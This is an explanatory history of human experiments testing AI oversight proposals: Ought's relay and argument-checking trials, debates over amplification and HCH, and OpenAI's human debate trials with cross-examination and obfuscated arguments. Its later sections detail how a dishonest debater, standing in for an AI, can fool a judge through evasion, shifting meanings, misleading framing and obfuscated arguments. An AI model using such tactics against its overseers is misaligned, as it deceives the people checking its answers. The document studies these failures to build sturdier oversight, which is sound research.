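From September to November 2018, Ought also tried passing a task along a line of people. The tasks came from Project Euler, a collection of puzzles that require mathematical insight and a working program. In one, the solver must count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player worked for ten minutes in a shared document and a code editor, then handed both to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Unlike Mosaic users, relay players did not have to divide the problem, because Ought wanted to see what strategies they would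 invent.

Goldhaber and Evans reported that 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. They concluded that a relay is probably less efficient than one person working alone when the players are inexperienced, but they did not compare the two rigorously.

The low success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Ought recorded 281 turns, an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes, so the average problem got about as much time as one person would have spent on it, with little left for reading other people's notes. Some players could not have solved the problems alone either, so a relay might have failed because its players lacked the skill.

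More time did not always help. In the longest relay, 41 players worked for nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress, but one line of their program still contained an error at the end. One player explained that finding such an error often requires understanding both the problem and the program, which is difficult in ten minutes.

Other relays went better. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and reached the correct answer. The player who described the difficulty with errors sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

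When a reader asked what the relay had shown about factored cognition, Goldhaber replied that there was not much to conclude. The groups had found the problems hard, but he could not tell whether this was because of the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next published trial was about checking arguments instead of solving problems. Evans said the aim was to learn, using people and no machine learning, whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. The design combined isolated workers, as in amplification, with an opponent, as in debate.

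Ought (2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim, whether true or false, with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and rated how likely it was to hold. One judge might assume that four subclaims were true and rate whether the main claim followed from them, while another rated whether the quotations supported one of the subclaims.

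An argument passed only if every step passed, so the judges could reject a false claim by finding one bad step. At least four people rated each step, and Ought collected 2,722 ratings in all. It built 51 arguments and compared three versions of them. Of the 51, 49 had enough ratings at full length.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
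| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim, with quotations for and against it | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| A full argument of about four steps, each shown to separate judges | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so they were not relying on prior knowledge of the films. The quotations and the full arguments both helped, but rejecting every full argument would have been 51 per cent accurate, so the improvement was moderate.

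The result also depended on a rule that Ought chose after seeing the data. For the full arguments, a step failed if roughly the most sceptical of its judges gave it less than a 23 per cent chance. Under two other rules that Ought reported, accuracy fell to 59 and 55 per cent. The rule mattered because judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought also could not show that the full arguments worked better than the quotations alone, although the hope for amplification is that dividing questions further will make harder ones answerable.

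Under a looser rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of these cases the judges did not notice that some evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could not say so, because the rules allowed only quotations and the review contained no passage that made the point.

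Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The clues to their age were spread across the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. Similarly, some true claims failed because no single sentence proved them. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film avant-garde without using the word.

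Better rules might have prevented some of these errors. Ought proposed letting opponents write explanations, simplifying each step and building larger arguments, but had not yet tried these changes. Experts' mistakes in building the arguments also contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims under the looser rule. But the trial also favoured the method, because Ought's employees wrote the claims and chose ones that suited short arguments. Scattered evidence may be a more lasting problem, because even in a larger argument, someone has to notice that page 6 of the lease matters to page 61 before anyone can put the two together.

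### Whether small exchanges can carry deep understanding

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to amplification before Ought held its group sessions. In the exchange that MIRI published, he answered Christiano's challenge to name a bottleneck. He imagined workers who each live for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic, but are clever enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. He picked this example because, although people can picture a second derivative as acceleration, he knew of no everyday comparison that explains the whole method well enough for someone to use it in a design.

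Yudkowsky called a group that blindly runs a larger program a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written instructions. The workers' good intentions would not prevent harm, because they could not tell whether the program's methods served good or evil ends.

Ought demonstrated this kind of blind success on a small scale. Derek Elkins, one of its engineers, built a question-answering program called Affable that records a person's steps and reuses them. He worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Ought reported that Affable could then evaluate every further expression without human help. Small exchanges can therefore carry out any computation, given enough time, but Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone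 involved would understand it.

Christiano agreed that well-meaning workers could carry out a harmful computation, and that amplification would fail if they did. But he thought people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had little time. He suggested finding simple tasks about which he and Yudkowsky had different intuitions, and running the experiment. Ought's tasks were too easy for either success or failure to settle this disagreement, because one person could finish a reading question or a typical relay puzzle within an hour and a half without learning a new field.

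### Whether good divisions are scarce

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at technology start-ups, criticised the organisation analogy in a post he called a rant, adding that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He described HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves, as an infinite bureaucracy. He thought real bureaucracies fail largely because people are bad at finding new ways to divide a problem. He accepted that production lines and competitive markets divide some problems well, but argued that amplification would have to divide nearly every problem, and that one subproblem people could not divide might ruin the whole answer.

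In one of Wentworth's examples, which resembles the baker's situation, a business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expected that an owner who also knew the law would write a much better contract than the two of them could together. People have had this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it, but he saw no good general solution.

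A commenter with experience of engineering teams suggested a reason. Ten people can design a better product than any one of them, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until each understands much of the whole. For example, the best fix for a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, which is hard to see without knowing about both. The commenter thought the project would fail if a hundred people replaced the ten and each worked a tenth as long. Another commenter was more optimistic and argued that groups regularly achieve what individuals cannot, often by dividing the work, and that the benefits usually outweigh the drawbacks of bureaucracy.

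Wentworth cited Ought's relay as evidence. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. This fits the account of ten-page documents, but not Prize Strings, where players built on each other's work. The primality test divided a problem well, but the players in the 41-player relay never isolated their error. The relay supports the claim that hurried strangers often fail to divide a problem well. It did not last long enough to show whether practised teams would do better.

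### Shared aims and cheap labour

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, thought Wentworth relied too much on human institutions. He pointed out that people in an organisation have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help, and that organisations have to economise on labour because people are expensive. Neither is true of a tree of copies. Economists generally explain waste in firms and markets by assuming that people want different things, and Dai argued that most of the waste would disappear from their models without that assumption.

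Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats already mean well, and that people with the same aim still need to know what to do. A price gives people an incentive, but it also shows them how much something is worth to others. Another commenter described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic, whose members trusted each other completely to be honest about their exposure. They still spent hours each week negotiating what was safe, until they agreed that each person could do anything and pay the house a fixed price per unit of infection risk. That greatly reduced the negotiation.

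Dai answered that detailed, labour-intensive work need not be a problem for HCH, which in theory has unlimited labour. He was sceptical of HCH himself, but wanted to know why shared aims and unlimited labour would still not be enough.

Participants in Ought's trials had no departments to defend and little to gain by misleading each other, but they still found coordination slow and difficult. This supports Wentworth's view that politics is not the only obstacle. The trials are much weaker evidence about unlimited labour. The 41-player relay spent far more time on one problem than a single person would normally need, and the error remained, but 41 ten-minute turns are a tiny amount of work compared with the amount assumed in HCH.

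Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, added an argument about training. A company that adopts an elaborate procedure has to teach it to every employee, whereas a developer can teach it to one model and copy that model. The same budget can therefore achieve much better coordination. Shah also noted that amplification can grow quickly, since if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of training approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth accepted the argument about training, but said that if amplification depended on this advantage, its supporters should make it central to their proposals and test it with people. The argument from size did not persuade him, because bureaucracies seemed to him to get worse as they grew.

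Before anyone played, Shah predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, or over 250 hours of work. He also thought it plausible that on an easier problem the fifth player would ignore the notes and find the answer alone. These predictions did not make him pessimistic about amplification, because he thought copies of himself would do much better than a single copy if they had time to develop and learn a procedure.

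People in the relay did not have that time. Players needed several attempts to learn that they should make small contributions and leave the problem better organized for the next person, and most of them played only a few times. The Mosaic groups had more practice, but after seven sessions they still had no rules that everyone consistently followed.

### Whether more checking would help

Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, suggested in an exchange with Wentworth that HCH might devote more than 99 per cent of its labour to making its answers reliable. The person at the top would pass the question on unaltered to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other's work, much as scientists do. Collman thought the failures of bureaucracies mostly showed that HCH would be inefficient. He saw no strong reason to expect it to give a wrong answer instead of admitting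 its limits.

Wentworth replied that someone has to judge the checking. A person who cannot tell real experts from prestigious fakes probably cannot tell who else can, so asking more people does not help. Misunderstandings at the top are also hard to correct. If the baker asks whether her lease is safe and the copies take "safe" to mean "legally valid", a thousand teams may agree on an answer to a question she did not ask. Collman proposed that copies ask about ambiguities at every step and be able to trace a question back to its source. Wentworth doubted that the people running such a system would know which questions they had failed to ask.

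He also expected the tree to favour catchy messages over true ones. A copy far down might ignore its task and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the copies above find the message compelling, they will pass it on, and a very large tree will produce many such messages even if every copy means well. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the copies could run experiments, which would give them some evidence beyond what other copies told them. Collman was less confident about systems that developers could train in practice, because such elaborate checking would take too many resources.

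The 2020 trial was a small test of checking, with an opponent and several judges for each step. Under the rule that Ought fitted to the full arguments, only one false claim passed, but 14 of the 24 true claims failed. These errors are closer to what Collman expected, since a system that rejects too much is at least cautious. However, Ought could choose that rule only because it already knew which claims were true, which someone who needs HCH to answer a question would not know.

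## Debates between people and the borrowing of cross-examination, 2019–2020

Testing amplification takes many people, because each worker must answer without knowing what the others are doing. Beth Barnes, who had run trials of debate at OpenAI, pointed out in a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people. A debate follows one path through the tree, so it needs only two debaters and a judge.

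Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed having people play every part in a debate. Language models could not yet argue in ordinary language, and waiting until they could would have left the human judge, the most uncertain part of the debate proposal, untested. The method resembles the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction research, in which a person secretly operates what looks like a machine, except that in these debates everyone would know the debaters were people.

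Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. If debaters were picked at random, honest people might win only because the liars were inexperienced, so the debaters would need practice against strong opponents. Even then, there might be a better way of lying that nobody had found. The answer could also vary by judge. Irving and Askell pictured debate as an amplifier that would help judges above some threshold of ability overcome their biases, but would exploit the biases of judges below it. They called this only an intuition, and did not know which side of the threshold most people fall on.

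A useful test also needs a question whose answer the experimenters know and which the debaters know more about than the judge. The judge must find the wrong answer plausible but be able to check some of what the debaters say. If only the debaters saw how a coin landed, for example, their arguments can't show her which of them is right. Finally, the dishonest debater must not give himself away by hesitating or changing his tone of voice, since an AI system might show no such signs.

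Irving and Askell had tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. In one, about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal, a layperson who was present throughout chose the liar's answer because they misunderstood the question. The honest debater could not tell what the layperson was thinking, and so never corrected this easy mistake. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions, and other judges then read the finished transcript, which contained fewer clues about who was lying.

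### Physics puzzles and lay judges

OpenAI ran a longer series of debates in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wrote in *Writeup* that the team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader must say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing.

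One debater defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The judge was a layperson who had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time.

Even finding questions was difficult. The team tried a puzzle about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys, and found videos of it but no explanation that its debaters could defend. Other puzzles were vague. While preparing a dishonest argument, the team would notice that the supposedly wrong answer was reasonable under another reading of the question.

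In the first format, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and people who had read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. The workers rushed, so the team replaced them with intelligent, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still did not work reliably.

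The team then dropped the statistical comparison. It ran debates mostly among its own members, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, and changed the rules to prevent them. Barnes told AXRP that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this. The trials are good evidence about how dishonest debaters can win, because the team could examine each case in detail. They are weaker evidence that any set of rules works, since small changes in who was debating could have changed the outcome.

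### How the dishonest debater escaped

Unstructured debate failed first because the dishonest debater could avoid questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest debater replied by asking what uneven density meant, then added a question of his own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and both sides began repeating their most persuasive points.

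A more attentive judge would not necessarily have helped. Barnes compared her to someone listening to two physicists who each say that the other has made a mistake. She doesn't know which supposed mistake to pursue, but the physicists do. The team therefore introduced rounds in which the debaters narrow the dispute themselves:

1. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, using no more than 250 characters in all.
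2. Each lists objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections it has received. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. The next round concerns only one of the challenged objections.
5. When no challenged objection remains, or the debate reaches its limit of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

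In the 2018 prime-counting game, the dispute had narrowed in the same way until Alice had to defend a claim about a single number. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

The liar could also gain an advantage by controlling the framing. They could divide a problem in a misleading way and then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater then spent the rest of the debate attacking that argument and never presented a better one. Under the new rules, both debaters write at the same time, each must build their own argument, and each may object to the structure of the other's argument as well as to individual claims. Barnes and Christiano described a further rule from 2020 in *Debate update*. Under this rule, every round includes the question of which overall answer is better, given the claims in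 that round. An honest debater who cannot fault any one claim can choose to debate that question instead.

Barnes and Christiano listed several other problems and the rules that addressed them.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater keeps returning to the same question, so the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next topic |
| The debaters argue about whether a loosely worded claim counts as "true" | The judge decides which of two answers to a question is better |
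| A debater overstates how certain something is | The debaters state probabilities, and the score depends on their accuracy |
| The honest debater knows that one of two claims is false, but not which | Each debater judges the second claim on the assumption that the first is true |

The rule that deducts points for choosing the topic relies on the debaters' knowledge of where the mistakes are. Suppose a win is worth 100 points and each choice of topic deducts 5. An honest debater who knows where the error is can choose the topic four times to reach it and still finish with 80. A liar who uses topic choices to search a sound argument finds no error and loses the points deducted.

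The rule about probabilities corrects an incentive to exaggerate. If the honest debater says a claim is 98 per cent likely and the liar says 99.99 per cent, the liar will look better 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic score, the liar gains only about 0.02 points on the honest debater each time the claim is true, and loses about 5.3 points each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, he gains about 2 points and loses nearly 11.

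The 2019 rules also told the judge to assume that one debater was perfectly honest. She could then accept anything the debaters agreed on, and look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two long cases. Barnes and colleagues argued that the assumption need not be true. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy under such a judge, debaters do best by being honest. They were less sure that the assumption would work during training, when both debaters may start out dishonest. A judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them little reason to become slightly more truthful.

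Narrowing the dispute made it even harder to tell what debaters meant. A debater with 250 characters cannot define an unfamiliar concept precisely, and a later round removes much of the context that would have shown what a phrase meant. Barnes and colleagues gave the example of an iceberg in a tub, with a large air bubble inside the ice. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub.

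If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, its displacement does not change. If it means only the remaining ice, its displacement increases, but this does not make water spill. The dishonest debater switched between the two meanings, using "the iceberg" for only the ice when the honest debater challenged the increase, and for the ice and the air when the honest debater challenged the spilling. The honest debater sometimes managed to explain the switch to the judge within the character limit, but not reliably.

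### Questioning an earlier copy

The team introduced cross-examination to deal with debaters who changed what their earlier statements meant. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it doesn't know which meaning would now help the debater.

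Barnes and colleagues illustrated this with a dispute about primes. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She supports the claim by saying there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. Her argument relies on the ambiguity of "between". If it includes 5, there are two primes between 5 and 10, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime between 5 and 10 is 7.

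Before choosing an objection, Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.

| Answer | Error in Alice's argument | Bob's next step |
|---|---|---|
| It includes 5 | The two groups overlap, so their counts do not add up to the total | He objects to the structure of the argument |
| It excludes 5 | The second group contains only one prime | He objects to the second claim |
| Some copies include 5 and others exclude it | Alice has no fixed meaning | He shows the judge two contradictory answers |
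| The copy will not say | Alice has not made a definite claim | He quotes the refusal if she relies on the claim later |

In the team's example, the copy excludes 5. Bob therefore objects to the second claim, and the next round is about whether there are one or two primes between 5 and 10. If Alice says she meant to include 5, Bob quotes the copy's answer. The judge sees that Alice has changed her meaning, and Alice loses.

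Cross-examination happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the parts that a debater quotes. Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters, and a debater can ask the same question roughly ten times and pick which answer to show.

Barnes told AXRP that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but an opponent could ask about too many things for any list to cover. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a saved copy of the debater that did not know what had happened later. The copy's answers to every possible question are in effect fixed when it is saved, so nobody has to write them down.

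### Witnesses kept apart

Cross-examination in these debates takes its name from the courtroom, but its mechanism is closer to the older practice of questioning witnesses separately. In the story of Susanna, which Catholic and Orthodox Bibles include in the Book of Daniel, two elders accuse Susanna, a married woman, of meeting a young man under a tree in her garden. The assembly believes them and condemns her to death. Daniel separates the elders and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other an evergreen oak, so the assembly spares Susanna and puts the elders to death.

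The elders had agreed on a story but not on a detail they did not expect anyone to ask about. If Daniel had questioned them together, the second could have repeated the first one's answer. Because he kept them apart, each had to answer from memory or make something up.

Modern courts protect this kind of test by keeping witnesses from hearing one another's testimony. Under Rule 615 of the United States Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge must exclude witnesses from the courtroom if a party asks. Since 2023 the rule has also expressly allowed the judge to forbid others to tell excluded witnesses what was said. People who are parties to the case may stay, so if the baker sued her roofer, both could hear all the testimony, but the roofer's assistant would have to wait outside.

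A dishonest witness can reinterpret earlier answers more easily in ordinary cross-examination than in AI debate. For example, a roofer might testify that he had "finished the seal". When the opposing lawyer produces a photograph of a gap around the chimney, the roofer can see where the questions are leading and explain that he meant only the lower edge. The lawyer cannot go back and question the roofer as he was before he saw the photograph. In AI debate, the opponent can question an earlier copy of the debater, because a developer can save a model and run it again from the same point.

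The OpenAI trials used human debaters, who cannot be copied, so Barnes and colleagues had to find substitutes for copying. One was to backtrack when a debater's answer to a question about an earlier statement surprised the opponent. The two returned to the round in which the statement first appeared and continued from there with its meaning now fixed. This required good faith, since a losing debater could otherwise stall by backtracking repeatedly.

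The other substitute was much closer to Daniel's method, but the team had not yet tested it at the time of its first report. Each side had two members, and one member of each side left the room. Suppose Alice suspected Bob of changing his meaning. Bob's partner would come back, read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and say what it meant. Alice's partner would then read the whole debate and both answers, and guess which answer had come from Bob's partner. If the guess was correct, Alice's side won the debate.

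A commenter on the report found a serious flaw in this. Even if Bob had been perfectly consistent and the two answers were indistinguishable, Alice's partner would guess correctly half the time. A dishonest team that expected to lose the debate should therefore challenge at once. In the version Barnes and Christiano described in December 2020, the partner answers the question in the debater's place, which rewards teams for writing clear notes about what they mean.

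Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, and by August 2020 the team wanted outsiders to look for weaknesses in the debate rules. Barnes advertised for people who were good at physics, argument and deception, and who believed that a dishonest strategy could win. They would face honest debaters who had practised. The judges came from Mechanical Turk and had five minutes for the final round. According to Barnes and Christiano, the team accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The aim was to find judges who could follow an argument but did not already know the answer.

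### Two provers in separate rooms

Complexity theorists had studied a similar form of questioning since the 1980s. In *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) built zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Earlier constructions relied on the unproved assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The paper avoids this assumption by using two provers, each with unlimited computing power. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin. The paper compares them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and face an interrogator in separate rooms.

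Suppose the provers claim that they can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points have the same colour. The network has four points, and each is linked to all the others, so the claim is false. A verifier who asks a single prover about one link learns nothing, because the prover can always name two different colours.

With two provers, the verifier picks one of the six links at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the points at both ends. It then picks one of those two points at random and asks the second prover for that point's colour. The verifier rejects the claim if the first prover gives both points the same colour, or if the provers give different colours for the point they were both asked about.

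The second prover hears only the name of a point, not which link the verifier asked about, so its answer can depend only on the point. Whatever strategy the provers agree on, the second prover's answers therefore form a complete colouring, fixed before the questioning starts. With four points and three colours, at least two linked points in that colouring must match. If the verifier picks their link, the first prover has to report matching colours or contradict the second prover about at least one end, so the verifier catches the lie at least half the time.

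There are six links, so each round has at least a 1 in 12 chance of exposing the lie. After 50 rounds, dishonest provers have little more than a 1 per cent chance of passing them all. Honest provers with a real colouring always pass.

In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed that questioning several isolated provers is as powerful as consulting a fixed table of answers that the verifier has no reason to trust and that may be far too long to read in full. A single prover is harder to catch in a lie because it hears every question and only has to stay consistent with its earlier answers.

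The difference matters most for solutions too long to write out. A short program could define a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, about 10³⁰, by stating which pairs are linked. Deciding whether three colours are enough to give every linked pair different colours is a typical problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The solution is a list of 10³⁰ colours. If only one link joins points of the same colour, the verifier has almost no chance of picking that link at random.

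In 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund overcame this in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. They required the provers to encode the whole solution in a polynomial, so that an error in one place would affect almost every value the verifier might ask for. The sum-check protocol had used the same idea to catch a false total. They proved that MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs, equals NEXP.

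Debate with cross-examination can reach the same class without the polynomials, because an opponent can find the bad link. Suppose Alice falsely claims that three colours are enough for the large network. The system saves her state before Bob asks anything. Bob can then ask one copy of her for the colour of a point and another copy for the colour of a point linked to it. Neither copy knows about the other question, so the copies' answers define one colouring, which must have at least one link whose two points share a colour. Bob asks about that link and shows the judge the matching colours. If Alice had a valid colouring, no such link would exist.

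In ordinary debate, Alice hears Bob name both points before she answers "red and blue". Asking about 100 more points would commit her to only 100 more colours. Ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer can search the game one line of play at a time. Cross-examination can, because Alice is also constrained by her answers to questions that Bob never asks. Her answers are in effect an exponentially long document, from which the judge reads a few words.

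Barnes and colleagues explained the gain with a long computation, like the one in the million-step dispute. If the computer's state is too large for the judge to read, the claimant can describe the halfway point only vaguely, and may later interpret that description to suit whichever half the challenger picks. With cross-examination, the challenger can ask earlier copies of the claimant for single bits of the state and decide which half contains the error. The challenger repeats this until one step remains, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

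The proof, like the PSPACE theorem, assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, because Bob has to find one bad link among an astronomical number. Barnes and Christiano concluded at the end of 2020 that real debaters often cannot find the flaw in a long false argument, a problem they called obfuscated arguments.

### Copies that coordinate and honest witnesses who disagree

Because the copies are identical, they could follow the same plan without communicating. The multi-prover theorem already allows for this, since its provers may plan together for as long as they like. Planning only helps them choose which fixed set of answers to give. Ito and Vidick (2012), in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers*, showed that proofs for every problem in NEXP are possible even if the provers share quantum entanglement, which lets separated parties correlate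 their answers in ways that no plan could achieve.

The theorem requires that neither prover can work out what the verifier asked the other. A question about a colour only names a point, but a question in ordinary language can reveal much more. If Bob asks Alice's copy, "Does 'between 5 and 10' include the 5 that you have already counted?", the copy can tell that he is thinking of attacking the total. Bob may also have to use terms that came up only later in the debate, which could reveal what was said, much as someone in a courtroom might let a waiting witness know about it.

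A capable copy might not need such hints. Another commenter on the report observed that a debater's partner could win by predicting how the debate would go and giving the answer needed later. This could help a debater whose terms are vague enough for one careful answer to fit several later defences, but it would not save Alice in the primes example, where both meanings of "between" expose an error. Barnes and colleagues suspected that if a dishonest strategy could defeat cross-examination, it would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

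Cross-examination also relies on Bob knowing what Alice's copies will say. Barnes and colleagues assumed he would, because the debaters are copies of the same model. A commenter objected that two copies can learn different things if each concentrates on its own side. The reply was that developers could let the debaters share their internal computations as well as their trained network.

That might make the training unstable. A dishonest Alice needs her copies to agree with one another but to surprise Bob, who is also a copy of her. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Any reasoning that leads one team to agree on rock also leads the other team to play paper. They thought the corresponding debate game had no equilibrium, so training might never settle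 on a stable strategy.

Honest copies can also disagree, whereas honest provers in a multi-prover proof never contradict each other because they have unlimited ability and a fixed solution. For example, the roofer and his assistant may both have seen the seal go on but disagree about whether it was raining. One commenter worried that a debater would ask about something so obscure and irrelevant that two honest partners would probably give different answers. Somebody also has to decide which differences matter, since "dog" and "canine" usually mean the same thing but may not in a dispute about wolves.

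Letting the questioner select an answer increases the danger. If an honest copy misreads a question 5 per cent of the time and the opponent asks ten copies, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will misread it. The opponent can then show the judge only that answer. The judge, who believes that one debater never misleads, may take the slip as proof of lying. Showing her all ten answers would let her tell an honest debater's occasional slip from the answers of a debater who has no settled meaning.

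Research on real cross-examination gives another reason for caution. John Henry Wigmore, an influential American scholar of evidence law, considered cross-examination the law's greatest device for discovering the truth. Psychologists have since tested it on witnesses whose experiences they had arranged, so they had the independent record of events that Damaska said courts usually lack.

Zajac and Hayne (2003), in *I Don't Think That's What Really Happened*, studied five- and six-year-olds who had been on a surprise visit to a police station. An interviewer first asked the children straightforward questions about the visit. Months later, they answered questions modelled on a defence lawyer's, which challenged what they had said whether or not it was correct. Most changed at least some of their answers, often abandoning correct ones. Zajac and Hayne (2006) found that nine- and ten-year-olds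 resisted better but still became less accurate. Valentine and Maras (2011), in *The Effect of Cross-Examination on the Accuracy of Adult Eyewitness Testimony*, found that adults also changed correct answers under cross-examination.

These witnesses contradicted themselves without lying, because someone had pressed them to doubt their memories. A saved copy of a debater does not have to recall an event from months ago, and it has not been through hours of hostile questioning. But the 2019 rules limit only the length of a question, so an opponent could still ask a leading one, such as "Surely you meant the ice and the air?" Daniel asked each elder to name the tree and did not suggest an answer, which made his question harder to abuse.

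## Obfuscated arguments and the revised debate protocols, 2020–2026

By 2020, the debate rules developed at OpenAI made it hard for a dishonest debater to avoid questions or change the meaning of a statement. At the end of that year, Barnes and Christiano reported that a debater could obey all the rules and still win with an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot show the judge where the argument fails.

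### A hundred steps, one of them false

Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, is prime. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048 into 100 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor.

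Bob knows that exactly one claim is false, but he cannot say which one without making progress towards factoring the number. If he could always pick the right range, he could keep asking Alice to divide it into 100 smaller ones, and after about 150 rounds he would have the factor. The security of RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently.

If Alice chose the ranges so that each is equally likely to contain the factor, Bob's best estimate is that each claim is 99 per cent likely to be true. Alice says each is certain. When the judge examines a claim, she will find it true 99 times in 100.

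The judge may therefore become very confident in every step without being able to tell how likely the conclusion is, because it requires all 100 steps to be true. Suppose each step has a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If exactly one step is false, the chance is zero, and if the steps are either all true or all false, it is 99 per cent. To be 90 per cent sure of the conclusion without knowing how the errors are related, the judge would need an average confidence of 99.9 per cent across the steps.

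In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano worked out, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a final claim before favouring the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Two of these arguments had grown to around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because a true conclusion may also need 100 steps. A dishonest opponent can then say the same thing Bob said.

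| | False conclusion | True conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The debater defending it says | Every step is true | Every step is true |
| The opponent says | One step is false, but I don't know which | One step is false, but I don't know which |
| A randomly chosen step is | True 99 times in 100 | Always true |
| Steps the judge must check for a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw | 95 | There is no flaw to find |

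Barnes and Christiano did not expect the prime-number example to cause trouble in practice. An honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test is much easier than factoring a large number. The fact that no one has found a mistake would then be good evidence for the test but poor evidence for Alice's claims about the ranges.

Their physics puzzles had no such obvious difference. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer, then adds more claims in the same way. If the answer is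 wrong, ten such claims will include five false ones on average, and the debater doesn't need to know which they are.

An honest expert may find an obfuscated argument suspicious but be unable to explain why to a layperson. The expert's judgement may come from solving many similar problems rather than from steps that anyone could write down. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in many answers without being able to produce an equally convincing argument in simple steps.

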